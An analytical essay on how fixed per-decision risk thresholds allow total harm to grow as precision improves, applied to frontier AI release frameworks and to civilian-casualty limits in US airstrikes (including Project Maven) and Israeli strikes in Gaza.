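# Fixed acceptable-risk thresholds and how capability gains weaken them

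## How a limit on each decision can allow more total harm

An acceptable-risk threshold is a fixed limit on the harm or risk that an authority will tolerate from an activity. Regulators set such limits for aircraft, nuclear plants, medical devices and rocket launches. Armed forces use them to determine which airstrikes a local commander may approve and which need higher approval. Since 2023, several AI companies have published limits that govern when they may release a model. Thresholds are useful because someone decides in advance how much harm is too much, so later decision-makers only have to check whether each case falls below the limit.

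Most of these limits apply to one thing at a time, such as an hour of flight. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews limits from several industries, including aviation. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The rule doesn't cap the number of flight-hours, so if airlines fly twice as much, it allows twice as many such failures.

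This matters most where a technology is improving quickly. A more accurate weapon, or a device that errs less often, does less harm per use, so more of its possible uses fall below an unchanged limit. The total harm from all uses can therefore still rise.

### Limits on one decision and limits on the total

Safety engineers use "risk" to mean the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred deaths, for example, is an expected harm of 0.1 deaths. A per-decision limit caps the harm or risk of one act, product, model or incident, regardless of how many others there are. A total limit, which some writers call an aggregate threshold, caps the combined harm or risk of all decisions over a period, area or population. The non-combatant casualty value in American airstrikes is a per-decision limit. If a strike's expected civilian casualties exceed that value,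 a higher commander must approve it. An airport's quota for night flights is a total limit.

A limit's name is a poor guide to whether it covers total harm or only the harm from each decision, so it helps to check what the limit leaves uncounted. Many regulators have a "societal" risk threshold, which Koessler and colleagues explain usually concerns the deaths of a group of people in a single event. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. That limit covers everything that might happen at one plant in one year, but it doesn't restrict the number of plants. American launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, then merged them into one limit of about the same overall size, 100 in a million. The merged limit covers all three hazards together but still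 applies to each launch separately.

### A worked example

Suppose an authority considers 1,000 possible acts, with expected harms spread evenly from 0 to 10 units, and permits any act with an expected harm of 1 or less. It permits about 100 acts, which have an average expected harm of 0.5, so the total expected harm is about 50.

A system becomes more precise when it causes less unintended harm each time it does its task. If greater precision halves every harm, the harms range from 0 to 5, and a fifth of the acts fall within the limit of 1. The limit then allows 200 acts with the same average harm of 0.5, so total harm doubles to 100 even though each act is half as harmful. If greater precision instead cuts every harm tenfold, all 1,000 acts pass and total harm reaches 500.

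Total harm peaks at this point. Every act now falls within the limit, so any further gain in precision reduces the total. The total returns to 50 only when the original harms have been cut a hundredfold.

An inspector who sampled the permitted acts might miss all of this, because up to the tenfold cut only the number of permitted acts changes. The average one still causes a harm of 0.5 and the worst still causes 1.

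With a total limit of 50 instead, if the authority approves the least harmful acts first and stops when their harms sum to 50, it can allow 100 acts at the start, about 141 after the halving, about 316 after the tenfold cut and all 1,000 after the hundredfold cut.

| Cut in every harm | Acts passing a limit of 1 each | Their total harm | Acts allowed under a total limit of 50 | Worst act then allowed |
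|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Halved | 200 | 100 | 141 | 0.71 |
| Tenfold | 1,000 | 500 | 316 | 0.32 |
| Hundredfold | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.10 |

As the last column shows, the limit on total harm works like a per-decision limit that tightens automatically as acts become less harmful. Society therefore gets part of the improvement as more activity and part as less harm per act.

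The ordering is a generous assumption, since five acts with a harm of 10 each would also use up a total of 50. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continually estimating AI risk, makes the same point about the parts of a single system. It gives datasets, hardware and models separate risk budgets and notes that one part can exceed its budget while the system stays within the total, because unused budget elsewhere offsets the excess.

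### The general form

The result does not depend on an even spread. Let $M$ be the number of possible acts and $f$ the density of their original harms, so that $f(x)\,dx$ is the share of acts with a harm between $x$ and $x+dx$. Let $T$ be the limit, and let precision multiply every harm by a factor $k$, which starts at 1 and falls. An act whose original harm was $x$ now causes $kx$. It passes if $kx \le T$, which is to say if $x$ is no more than $a = T/k$. Total harm is then

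$$H(k) = M \cdot k \int_0^{a} x\,f(x)\,dx, \qquad a = T/k.$$

The factor $k$ enters twice. Outside the integral it shrinks the harm of every act that passes; inside, through $a$, it widens the range of acts that pass. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dH}{dk} = M\left[\int_0^{a} x\,f(x)\,dx - a^2 f(a)\right],$$

so total harm rises as $k$ falls whenever $a^2 f(a)$ is larger than the integral. For a small gain in precision, $a^2 f(a)$ measures the harm that newly admitted acts bring in, and the integral measures the harm saved on acts that were passing already. With harms spread evenly from 0 to 10, $f$ is 1/10, the first quantity is $a^2/10$ and the second is $a^2/20$. Additions outrun savings by two to one until $a$ reaches 10 and the supply of excluded acts is gone.

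A more realistic spread has many mild acts and progressively fewer severe ones, as in an exponential distribution with the same mean of 5. About 181 of the 1,000 acts pass at first, with a total harm of about 88. As each act's harm shrinks, the total rises to a peak of about 298 when harms are roughly one-ninth of their original size, and it returns to its starting level only when they are about 1/57 of that size. The total rises and then falls, as it does with the even spread, but its peak is lower.

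The condition fails when nearly every act already passes, so the limit no longer binds, or when few acts lie just above the limit, so a small gain in precision admits few new ones. In the second case, early results can be misleading. Suppose 100 acts have harms between 0 and 1, under the limit, and the other 900 have harms between 8 and 10, over it. Halving every harm admits no new acts and cuts the total from 50 to 25, so the limit appears to be working. Cutting the original harms tenfold admits all 900 at once, and the total rises to 815. A fall in total harm during early gains in precision is therefore weak evidence about later gains, unless somebody also knows the harms of the acts that were above the limit.

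### The duty to reduce harm

Many regulatory systems also require operators to cause as little harm as is feasible, even below the limit. Safety engineers call this ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle that Koessler and colleagues trace to Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. It usually sets two limits. Above the higher one, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing risk until the cost of further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

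The law of war has a comparable duty to take precautions, separate from the proportionality test, which weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage. According to Just Security's *avoiding collateral damage on the battlefield*, the duty to take precautions protects civilians better in practice, because proportionality compares two dissimilar things that are both hard to measure.

A duty to reduce the harm of each permitted act helps, but it doesn't limit the number of acts. If it halved the harm of every permitted act after the tenfold gain in the worked example, the total would drop from 500 to 250, still five times the starting figure. The two-limit form also weakens as precision rises, because greater precision moves acts below the lower limit, where the duty no longer applies.

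### Four ways a limit loses force

The calculations so far assume a fixed list of possible acts, a fixed limit, and that everyone measures harm correctly. Without these assumptions, a limit can become less effective in four ways: more acts fall within it; acts take fewer resources and people propose more of them; better safeguards lower the assessed risk; or someone changes the limit, or the baseline from which harm is measured, once the limit starts to block acts.

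**More acts can pass the limit when precision improves**, as in the worked example, even if everyone acts in good faith. This is hard to show in a real case because it requires evidence about acts that the authority refused, or that nobody submitted, before precision improved. Records of approved acts are not enough.

**More acts are proposed.** Here the number of possible acts, $M$, grows. If harms halve and the number of proposals also doubles, 400 acts pass in the worked example and total harm is 200, four times the original. Air power is a possible example of such growth. Conetta (2017) estimated that destroying a target might now take an eighth as many aircraft and 2% as many weapons as in the Vietnam era, and asked whether better targeting lowers the threshold for going to war and so raises total deaths. The bombing figures cannot answer that question, because they measure the aircraft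 and weapons needed per target, not how many more strikes or wars result from needing fewer.

For AI the case is more explicit, at least in the models that researchers build. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from each kind of cyberattack as

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts per year, $P$ the probability that an attempt succeeds and $h$ the harm of a success. In their central calculation AI raises the number of attempts and, for the less sophisticated attackers, the success rate, while harm per successful attack stays fixed. A limit on the harm of one incident would not register any of that increase. They are careful about this when they compare their yearly totals with the billion-dollar figure in California's AI law, which refers to a single incident. Jackson, Raman and colleagues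 (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, likewise list higher attack throughput and lower barriers for novices among the ways that AI adds to cyber risk.

Harms can multiply without attackers. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) expected the most probable serious harms to come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical domains, for example through large-scale discrimination. Such harm is hard to notice and hard to cap. The 2026 paper *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* describes an institution that keeps relying on similar AI recommendations and so entrenches one bias across many cases, though no single event reveals it.

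**Better safeguards lower the assessed risk.** Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, which is the risk before any safeguards, from residual risk, which is what remains after accounting for them. Limits normally apply to residual risk. If a safeguard works, a system that used to exceed the limit now meets it, and its remaining risk adds to the total. If the safeguard works less well than its owner believes, actual harm exceeds the limit even though the system is recorded as compliant.

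The second possibility grows more serious as systems become more capable. If a model has an inherent risk of 100 and the limit is 1, its safeguards must stop 99% of the harm. If they stop only 98.1%, the residual risk is 1.9. A later model with an inherent risk of 1,000 needs safeguards that stop 99.9%, and the same shortfall of 0.9 percentage points leaves a residual risk of 10. Anterola and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with their cyber model. On their central assumptions, which they describe as illustrative, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would create to keep the added yearly harm below a billion dollars. They present this figure as a target for auditors and do not suggest that any existing access scheme meets it.

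Koessler and colleagues point out that a fixed limit stops a company from deciding after the fact that a high risk was acceptable, but also gives it a reason to produce a low estimate. Estimates of AI risk are uncertain enough to leave plenty of room for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one developer that promised enough protection to continue "in a safe manner" without explaining why residual risk would stay within its tolerance once a model crossed the danger threshold and the safeguards met their own threshold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin to absorb errors in risk estimates, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often leave it out.

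**Somebody rewrites the limit or its baseline.** The simplest way is to amend the limit to a higher number. The developer's framework just mentioned lets its thresholds change, with board approval, if public evidence emerges that models beyond them pose no significant catastrophic risk. That reason is defensible, but a company under commercial pressure would cite it too, so outsiders would find it hard to tell which motive was behind a change.

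Total risk can also grow when the limit stays the same but the baseline moves. AI developers increasingly judge their models by marginal risk, which is the risk that a system adds to what already exists. The baseline may be the world before modern AI or the world including every rival model now on sale. Suppose each new model may add at most 1 to the existing risk, and ten models in succession each add exactly 1. If the baseline is updated after each release, all ten pass and risk rises by 10, whereas the second model would fail against a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that every model can look incrementally safe while the accumulated risk becomes unacceptable, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

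*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. This comparison has some merit, because a company's strict safeguards protect nobody from a rival's equally capable but unguarded model. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if risk does not grow with the number of people using weakly protected models, and that it very probably does grow for accidents such as bad health advice. They add that a regulator would be unlikely to let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

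European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the current state of the art, so the baseline tightens as the state of the art gets safer. By contrast, a baseline set by rivals' least protected models loosens over time.

### Why capability thresholds first become stricter

Much of the AI policy in question sets no limit on harm. Koessler and colleagues distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds, a distinction the field now relies on. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, for instance that a model must not raise the probability of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold is something an AI system can do, such as guiding a novice through the acquisition of a biological weapon, that triggers additional safety measures. The capability is an imperfect proxy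 for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how able they are and how well society has prepared.

Koessler and colleagues advised companies to use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. They said a company should first define risk thresholds, then build risk models, which trace the paths from a capability to a harm, and use them to find the level of capability at which risk would exceed the threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company relies mainly on it to make decisions. Risk thresholds are better in principle, but nobody can yet estimate the risk of a frontier model reliably, and tests of capability are much less uncertain. Koessler and colleagues therefore wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, and to carry more weight if the estimates improve.

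Developers have adopted the second half of this advice more readily than the first. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that capability thresholds were still the usual criterion, and that they were often only loosely connected to the likelihood of harm. Jackson and colleagues argue that capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks themselves, and that testing for them gives neither the probability nor the severity of a harm. If five models each stay below a capability threshold, their total risk therefore cannot be calculated from those thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues also report that developers often have no criteria for accepting the combined risk, or only implicit ones.

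Technical progress also has the opposite effect under a capability threshold, where it moves models from unrestricted to restricted, whereas in the worked example it moves acts from forbidden to permitted. For example, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. It applies to any model that can be shown to complete the whole attack at least sometimes. No model released before 2026 did so even once, so the threshold would have restricted none of them. With no change in wording, it would cover two leading models released in April 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation.

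A capability threshold takes effect as models become more capable. Wider use of models below the threshold can still add to total harm, which the threshold doesn't measure, but neither wider use nor greater capability lets a dangerous model avoid it. Decisions made after a model crosses the threshold can weaken it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks under which a developer may pause deployment or further development until its mitigations are sufficient. The decision then depends on the assessed strength of the safeguards, which is open to the errors described above, or on whether the company keeps the threshold unchanged. Some developers stop a release when a model crosses the threshold, while others require stronger protections. Stopping the release leaves less room for optimism about safeguards but probably creates more pressure to change the threshold.

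A threshold that doesn't specify a computation budget can change in effect even if its wording stays the same. Success on the simulated network rises with the amount of computation a model may use, with no sign of a plateau. A model that fails every attempt on one budget might succeed on a larger one, so Anterola and colleagues include a fixed budget in the threshold.

### The objection from benefits

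A limit that allows more acts also allows more of the benefits people undertake them for. On this view, the rise from 50 to 500 in the worked example may mean that the limit is working as its designers intended, allowing each act as soon as it becomes safe enough.

The example supports this if every act has a benefit of 2, in the same unit as the harms. The per-decision limit then allows 100 acts at the start, with a net benefit of 150, and 1,000 acts after the tenfold gain in precision, with a net benefit of 1,500. A total limit of 50 would have stopped at 316 acts and a net benefit of 582, forgoing most of the gain to keep total harm lower. But if every act has a benefit of only 0.4, the per-decision limit produces a net loss of 100 after the gain in precision, while the total limit produces a net gain of about 76. The two rules differ over 684 acts with an average harm of about 0.66, so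 the per-decision limit is better only if the average benefit of those acts is higher than that.

Koessler and colleagues accept the principle behind the objection, that greater benefits can justify a less strict threshold. They hold that benefits should be weighed when someone defines the threshold, whatever rules apply when others later use it. Maritime regulators have tried to do this systematically. They worked out from aviation how much social benefit, measured by company revenues, should accompany the risk of one death, and applied that ratio to shipping. Such a method allows permitted harm to grow with the activity, provided the benefits grow too.

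The objection does not automatically justify keeping an old limit. An authority that chose a limit of 1 when 100 acts could pass was considering those acts and their benefits. The 900 that pass later may be less valuable, since people tend to do the most worthwhile things first, or more valuable, because they replace something worse that no limit covered. Either way, the authority has to reconsider the limit. Koessler and colleagues observe that this will be difficult for AI because some of the largest benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances, may never appear in a company's revenue. The harms can also fall on people who never used the product.

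## Civilian casualty limits in United States airstrikes

The law of war restricts the civilian harm that an air attack may cause but sets no numerical limit. From the early 2000s until 2018, the United States added one, which came to be called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV). Both limits apply to each attack separately, so US airstrikes are an obvious place to look for the pattern in the worked example. The number of strikes did grow, and in Somalia civilian deaths rose with it. But the numerical limit rarely stayed the same for long, and other things always improved alongside precision.

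### The legal test for one attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States has not ratified it, but *Precision attack and international humanitarian law* (Schmitt, 2005) treats the rule as customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the treaty. Schmitt stresses that the standard is "excessive" harm, not "extensive" harm. A strike expected to kill fifty civilians can be lawful if the military gain is great enough, and even one expected death can make a strike unlawful if the gain is trivial. Nobody has set a fixed ratio of civilian deaths to military gain, and in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, the former military lawyer Geoffrey Corn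 points out that commanders have no table showing how many civilian deaths a tank or a command post is worth.

A commander who orders 200 strikes makes 200 such comparisons, and the rule does not require anyone to add up the expected deaths across them. The Statute of the International Criminal Court refers to the "overall" military advantage, which Schmitt reads as a warning against judging an attack in total isolation. That wording broadens only the advantage side of the comparison, so if anything it makes a single strike easier to justify. Proposals to weigh the harm of a whole campaign, known as strategic proportionality, go well beyond the Statute's wording.

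The duty to take precautions applies even to an attack that passes this test. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must attack the one that endangers civilians least. What is feasible depends on the attacker's equipment, so the duty becomes stricter as technology improves, and an air force with satellite imagery and guided bombs must do more than one without them. According to Schmitt, however, no state has to buy precise weapons, and a commander who expects fighting in cities later may save the most accurate bombs for then.

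### From an estimate to an approval

If analysts found an enemy command post in a house on a city street, planners first studied who lived nearby and when people came and went. They then chose a bomb, fuze, angle of attack and time of day, and used software to estimate how many civilians the strike would kill. If the estimate was too high, they could try a smaller bomb or a different hour and estimate again.

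They compared the final estimate with the NCV for that operation. If the estimate was no higher than the NCV and the attack also met the legal test, the strike commander could approve it. If the estimate was higher, the commander had to ask someone more senior. According to Defense Daily, that could be the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defense secretary or the president.

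A former senior military lawyer told BuzzFeed News that the NCV was a way of deciding who could approve an attack, not whether the attack could happen. But at least one soldier lower in the chain of command seems to have treated the number as permission. When an intelligence official asked a team in the special operations drone programme how they decided that too many civilians were present, the soldier answered, "As long as it's under 10, we're good to take the shot."

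A more accurate bomb can carry a smaller charge, which lowers the estimate of civilian deaths, so a strike that once needed a general's approval can fall within a local commander's authority. Whether total harm then rises depends on whether the general would have approved the strike. If the general would have refused, the case matches the worked example. If the general would have agreed, the better bomb saves time and may save lives, and the NCV does not affect the outcome.

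### How the number changed

The practice of setting civilian casualty limits grew out of a cancelled strike. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house. A lawyer at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East and nearby countries, stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were not civilians. Peter Gersten, the Air Force officer who headed the Predator operations cell, told Defense Daily that Central Command held a conference some months later to agree on limits in advance. He said the main purpose was to keep lawyers and other "second guessers" from blocking commanders' strikes.

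For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the limit was 30 expected civilian deaths per strike. A strike expected to kill more needed the defense secretary's approval. Schmitt, using a count from Human Rights Watch, notes that American forces struck twenty such targets. If the estimates were right, those strikes alone would have killed more than 600 civilians. But Human Rights Watch judged that the bombing did little harm to the civilian population overall, so some of the estimates were probably too high.

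Later values were lower. BuzzFeed News reports a value of 6 for Iraq after 2010 and as low as 1 for Afghanistan during the surge of American troops, when officials feared a backlash over civilian deaths. In the campaign against Islamic State, which began in 2014, the value for most targets was zero. Important targets had their own values. Gersten recalls 30 for Osama bin Laden, compared with typically zero for a low-level commander.

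From late 2015 the NCV was as high as 10 in some areas, and press reports soon afterwards put it at 5 for operations in Iraq. Defense Daily dates the relaxation to the end of 2016. These accounts may all be correct, because the value could vary by force and even by operation, and the military usually kept it secret. In 2018 the Pentagon removed the NCV from its doctrine.

Even an NCV of zero allowed some civilian deaths, because it required only that planners estimate zero deaths. In March 2015 an American aircraft struck an Islamic State checkpoint near Hatra in northern Iraq under an NCV of zero and probably killed four civilians, one of them a child. Over the whole campaign, the American-led coalition counted roughly 35,000 strikes and acknowledged about 1,400 civilian deaths, or 0.04 per strike. Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian harm, put the deaths at 8,000 or more,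 or about 0.23 per strike. Both averages round to zero, so a planner who estimated every strike at its average harm and rounded to whole people would have found all 35,000 within the limit.

### Why the Pentagon dropped the NCV

A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that the department removed the civilian casualty limits because it "did not find them to be either effective or useful". The experience of Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and 2016, supports this. When an estimate exceeded the limit, he telephoned his superiors. He remembers waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15. He said that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best.

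The limit may have been more than a formality even if senior officers approved every request. Gersten was recalling only his own requests, and officers learn what their superiors will accept. His tally leaves out any strikes that he or others never proposed because the expected civilian casualties looked too high for approval or the call would take too long. Pilots, congressional officials and military leaders complained to BuzzFeed News that the zero-casualty policy severely limited the number of strikes against Islamic State, which is some reason to think such strikes existed. Both accounts can be true if the NCV mainly delayed or discouraged strikes and hardly ever led to refusals.

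David Deptula, a retired general who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, objected that the zero standard was far stricter than the law required. He argued that it also slowed the campaign against Islamic State, which gave the group more time to commit atrocities. A former official added that fighters who hear a president rule out strikes near civilians will always travel with a woman and a child in the car.

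Airwars and Human Rights Watch wanted to keep a numerical limit or something similar. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, argued that air commanders are too far from the people on the ground and need a check that makes them think about civilians. He also said there was "strong evidence" that a lower NCV led to fewer civilian deaths, but gave no figures. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch called the NCV a "forcing mechanism" because without it nobody has to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable in a new war.

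Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting planner who now advises the Dutch organisation PAX, thought the NCV had served little purpose because nobody compared casualty estimates with the deaths that followed. The military had stopped its ground investigations in 2015. When Garlasco worked on targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, his team used old census figures to guess who was in a building. Larry Lewis of the research group CNA also reported differences between predicted and actual harm, and rejected the Pentagon's claim that it was impractical to measure how well its estimation software worked.

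In March 2017, an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound-class guided bomb on two snipers in a building in the al-Jadidah district of Mosul. The blast set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The investigating officer found that the general who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside and would have refused if he had known. No NCV, however low, would have flagged the strike, because the estimate did not include the people who died.

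### Whether precision widened the range of targets

Schmitt writes that greater precision allows attacks on targets that were previously off-limits because the likely civilian harm was excessive, especially in cities and at sites with both civilian and military uses. Since such attacks usually cause some civilian harm, opening more targets brings "a net increase in potential harm to the civilian population".

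He also gives reasons to expect the opposite. An accurate bomb is more likely to hit the right target, does less damage around it and is less likely to need a second attempt. A commander who wants to silence a transmitter may be able to cut its power supply and leave the building standing. Because each result takes fewer missions, the war may end sooner. Later in the article he concludes that technology has "expanded the universe of strikeable targets" without a commensurate increase in civilian harm. Total harm could still have risen under that description, for example if the number of strikes doubled and civilian deaths rose by half.

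According to Schmitt, guided munitions made up 8.8% of attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, about a third of munitions over Kosovo in 1999 and 68% in Iraq in 2003. One popular guidance kit cost about $20,000 and could be fitted to bombs the military already owned. These figures don't show how many of the targets struck in 2003 would have been rejected in 1991. Measuring that would require records of the targets that planners rejected because of expected civilian deaths, and new estimates of those deaths with the newer weapons. Without such records, the claim that the target list widened is a plausible argument by an expert on the law, and nobody has measured the effect.

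### Somalia before and after Project Maven

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017, first used AI to pick out vehicles and people in drone video. The software reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for Airwars and The Intercept. Airwars had tracked alleged American strikes in the country for years, so Shabibi could compare its records for the two years before that date with those for the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

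| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 people. Roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the increase in strikes, and the other 19 to the increase in deaths per strike.

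Greater precision does not easily explain the higher toll. It could if Maven made strikes possible in more crowded places than before, much as the average harm rose in the earlier example when 900 severe acts passed the limit at once. A simpler explanation is that the strikes did not become more precise. Bot Mutiny cites the journalist Katrina Manson's finding that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. Those figures are not specific to Somalia, and the developers had used drone footage from there to train the models. Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, not that it caused more. Palantir, which now builds Maven's main software, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

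The rules for strikes had also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" (The Intercept, 2019). The designation lifted an Obama-era requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military used contractors more. Because the designation came nine months before Maven, the "before" period includes nine months of looser rules. The comparison would be more informative if it also divided the strikes at March 2017.

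A few disastrous attacks can also dominate totals this small. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) concerns two attacks in Yemen whose toll was well above the four-year minimum for Somalia. Nobody outside the military can separate strikes that used AI from those that did not, and the military may be unable to do so itself. After Airwars and The Independent investigated a 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a student, a spokesperson said the military could not tell whether particular strikes had relied on machine learning.

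### The strike count in Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was far larger. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), by Brian Hudson, puts the number of American strikes at 13,500, almost all of them supported by Maven, and credits the figure to a Reuters story of 20 March. That story is unlikely to be the source, because Central Command was still counting about 9,000 targets in late March, as Phillips (2026) reported in *CENTCOM*. The Reuters story, which also ran in Free Malaysia Today as *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), mentions only "thousands" of strikes over three weeks.

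A better-supported figure is "more than 13,000 targets", which The Free Press Journal quotes from General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, gave the same number for 38 days of war and said that the Maven Smart System, the programme's current planning software, had supported missions across the whole battlefield. Both figures count targets, each of which may take several strikes, and both stop at day 38. *US military completes 12th straight night of strikes on Iran* (Singh, 2026) described a new series of attacks in July, and the war was still going on in late November.

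Maven most clearly changed the speed of targeting. It combines satellite, drone and radar data on one map, suggests which aircraft or missile to use, and lets the user order the strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts the first day's total at more than 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A force can therefore propose more strikes even if its weapons become no more accurate.

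Speed may even make strikes less precise. Caine said that more than 4,000 of the targets had emerged in real time, and Schmitt observed two decades earlier that the more urgent a target is, the less chance there is to assess it. Stanley argues that people and machines will make fewer mistakes if they check each other's work. On the first day of the war, however, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school beside a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because of outdated intelligence. The Pentagon has not disclosed what part AI played. As in Mosul, a limit on expected casualties could not have accounted for children the planners did not know were there.

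By then the Pentagon had gone eight years without an NCV in its doctrine and had loosened other controls. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration had let lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force and had widened the categories of target. In 2025 it ended a programme that required closer study of the civilian population before an attack. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, adds that the Pentagon scrapped a records database, which will make the effects harder to study. In Iran, as in Somalia, rules, tempo and technology all changed within a short time, so nobody can isolate the effect of precision from the totals.

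### Fox's precision paradox

Amos Fox, a retired American army officer who writes on military theory, uses the phrase "precision paradox" for a different problem. A strike can hit exactly where the crew aimed and still fail to achieve its military purpose. The attacker then has to strike again, perhaps many times, and the destruction accumulates. Suppose one heavy raid would achieve its purpose and kill ten civilians. If achieving the same purpose takes twenty precise strikes that each kill one civilian, the precise method kills twice as many.

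The additional harm in the worked example comes from targets that used to be off-limits, while in Fox's argument it comes from repeated attacks on targets that were always permitted. A lower NCV would send some of the newly accessible targets back to senior officers, but it would do little to limit the repeated attacks, because each has a low casualty estimate.

Schmitt expected precision to reduce the need for repeated strikes, but the Iran war gives some support to Fox. In the spring, Caine reported that American forces had destroyed more than 450 missile storage facilities and 801 drone storage sites, and had eliminated about 80% of Iran's air defences. In July, Central Command again announced strikes on missile and drone storage and on air defences. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that leaders had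 confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. However, Iran may have built or repaired the July sites after the earlier strikes, so the later ones may reflect its recovery as much as any failure of the first.

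## Israel's per-strike and daily limits in Gaza

For about two days in October 2023, the Israeli military had two limits on civilian harm in Gaza, one for each strike and one for all strikes in a day. It then dropped the daily limit and kept the per-strike one. The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) describes both limits, based on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials.

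The military leadership raised the per-strike limit by order on the first day of the war, so this is not a case of greater precision weakening a fixed limit. Technology still mattered, because it supplied targets much faster and changed how officers estimated the number of civilians at each one.

### The orders of October 2023

Israeli protocol has four levels of risk to civilians. Level Zero allows none, Level One allows up to five civilian deaths, Level Two up to ten and Level Three up to 20. Level Three became the standard on 7 October, hours after Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel, killed up to 1,200 people and seized about 250 hostages.

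| Date | Civilians that officers could put at risk |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often none, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more per strike |
| 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Up to 20 per strike |
| 8 October, 10:50 p.m. | Up to 20 per strike and 500 a day in total |
| 10 October | Up to 20 per strike, with no daily limit |
| 5 November | More than 10 only with special permission, if the target was a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat |
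| Late January 2024 | More than 10 only with special permission, except for the most senior Hamas commanders |

The Times also reported that senior commanders exceeded the new limit on a few occasions, approving strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew would each endanger more than 100 civilians. One such strike, in late October, killed the commander Ibrahim Biari and, by Airwars' estimate, at least 125 other people.

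Kingsley sometimes writes of "endangering" civilians and sometimes of "risking killing" them. The difference matters if officers counted everyone in a building, since some people would probably survive. The American NCV counted expected deaths, so the Israeli figure of 20 may not be directly comparable with the American figure of 30 for Iraq in 2003.

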